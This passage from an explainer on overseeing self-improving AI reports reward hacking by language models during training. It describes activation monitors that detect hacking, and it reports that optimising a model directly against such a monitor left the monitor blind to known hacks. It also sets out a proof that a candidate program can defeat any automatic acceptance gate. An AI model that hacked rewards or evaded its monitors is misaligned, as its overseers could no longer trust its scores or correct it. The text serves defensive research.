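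Hacking fell during the AIDE² run, which selected agents by a hidden grade. This is some evidence for held-out scoring, though the cause of the fall is uncertain. Some developers apply a similar rule during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes how agents first searched the training tasks for exploitable flaws so that the developers could repair them. During training, an AI grader set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but this figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

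Held-out tests become less reliable with use. Each decision to accept or reject a rewrite reveals up to one bit about the hidden tests, so 100 decisions could in principle reveal the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* makes a similar point about hidden evaluators, which a system can learn to predict from their past decisions. An agent's owners therefore need a supply of new tasks and a final set that they never use for selection. Iacob and colleagues used separate tasks for giving the agents feedback, choosing between them and measuring the final result.

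### Watch for drift as the system changes

Developers can also look for signs that a system has found a shortcut (premise 4). A monitor may reveal the shortcut before the loop has built on it for many rounds, but it does not remove the shortcut. A detector also usually needs examples of the behaviour it should detect, and a model that has not yet started to hack cannot provide them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a monitor for reward hacking before the model had learned to hack. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly ever hacked its coding tests, so they had another model write examples of reasoning that used an exploit, considered and rejected one, or never mentioned one. They fed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor to recognise exploitation from the model's internal activity. They then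 applied the monitor, unchanged, to a later version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

The monitor caught every hacked answer among 553 responses and wrongly flagged 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, including one in which the model committed to a hack but ran out of space before writing any code. Within responses, the monitor scored a randomly chosen hacking token (a word or part of one) higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking token 99.5% of the time.

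The researchers also used the monitor to suppress hacking by adjusting the model's internal state to lower the monitor's score whenever it rose. On 64 problems, this cut detected hacking from 37.5% to zero and kept all 12 honest solutions that had passed, though more problems ended without an answer.

This is a strong result for one model and one set of exploits. The researchers already knew how a model could cheat the tests and wrote their examples accordingly. The training they studied also adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the later model's internal activity probably still resembled the original's. A self-improving system that moved to an entirely new model would need a new monitor.

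Using a monitor to guide training makes the monitor itself a target for optimisation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried this in two ways. In one, training reduced the reward for passages the monitor flagged, and the monitor could still detect nearly all known hacks after 720 training steps. In the other, the training algorithm directly adjusted the model's weights to lower the monitor's score. By the end, the original monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking when the researchers fed them through the model.

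A monitor can lose its accuracy even if the model never hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty suppressed all hacking, but the model's internal activity gradually shifted until the monitor almost never raised an alarm. Tests on older examples indicated that the monitor would probably have missed any later hacks. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model isn't hacking, and developers need to test the monitor regularly on known hacks.

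### What no automatic gate can guarantee

All these rules rely on some procedure that accepts or rejects changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, in the most general setting, no such procedure can be perfect.

The proof treats agents as computer programs. Give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. A program q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate is a program V that takes p and q as input, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The main theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete.

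To see why, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now build a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

- if V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0
- if V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1

A gate that decides whether an agent should replace its program p with a new program q can always be made to err. q can be written to compute the gate's decision about q itself, then perform better than p exactly when that decision is to reject. The gate therefore either accepts a useless change or rejects an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as programs can achieve at least two different scores.

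The theorem assumes that candidates can be any program, including one that has no time limit or contains a copy of the gate, and it requires the gate to be right about every possible pair. Letting the gate make random choices and err at most a third of the time does not avoid the theorem, because an ordinary program could work out the gate's most likely answer for every pair. Asking only for a procedure that finds some improvement whenever the system proposes one does not help either. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists.

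Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore the guarantee. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for a fixed time, it can try them all. Suppose the gate allows each of 20 candidates an hour, so a full round of tests may take 20 hours. The troublesome candidate has to run the whole gate before it answers, so it will run out of time and score 0.

This guarantee covers only performance within the time limit, so it does not prevent the gradual loss of slower abilities described earlier. Real self-improving agents already work with timeouts and finite budgets, so in practice the gap between measured score and true quality matters more for them than a program that contradicts its own evaluator.

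Designers can also guard against bad changes by giving up some good ones. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many good ones. A company could be similarly strict with its research agent by allowing only edits whose effects it can test fully, such as changes to a short list of settings.

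The theorems do not cover a gate that includes human review, because a human judgment is not the output of a program that always finishes. They therefore do not show whether human reviewers would catch the changes that an automatic gate misses.
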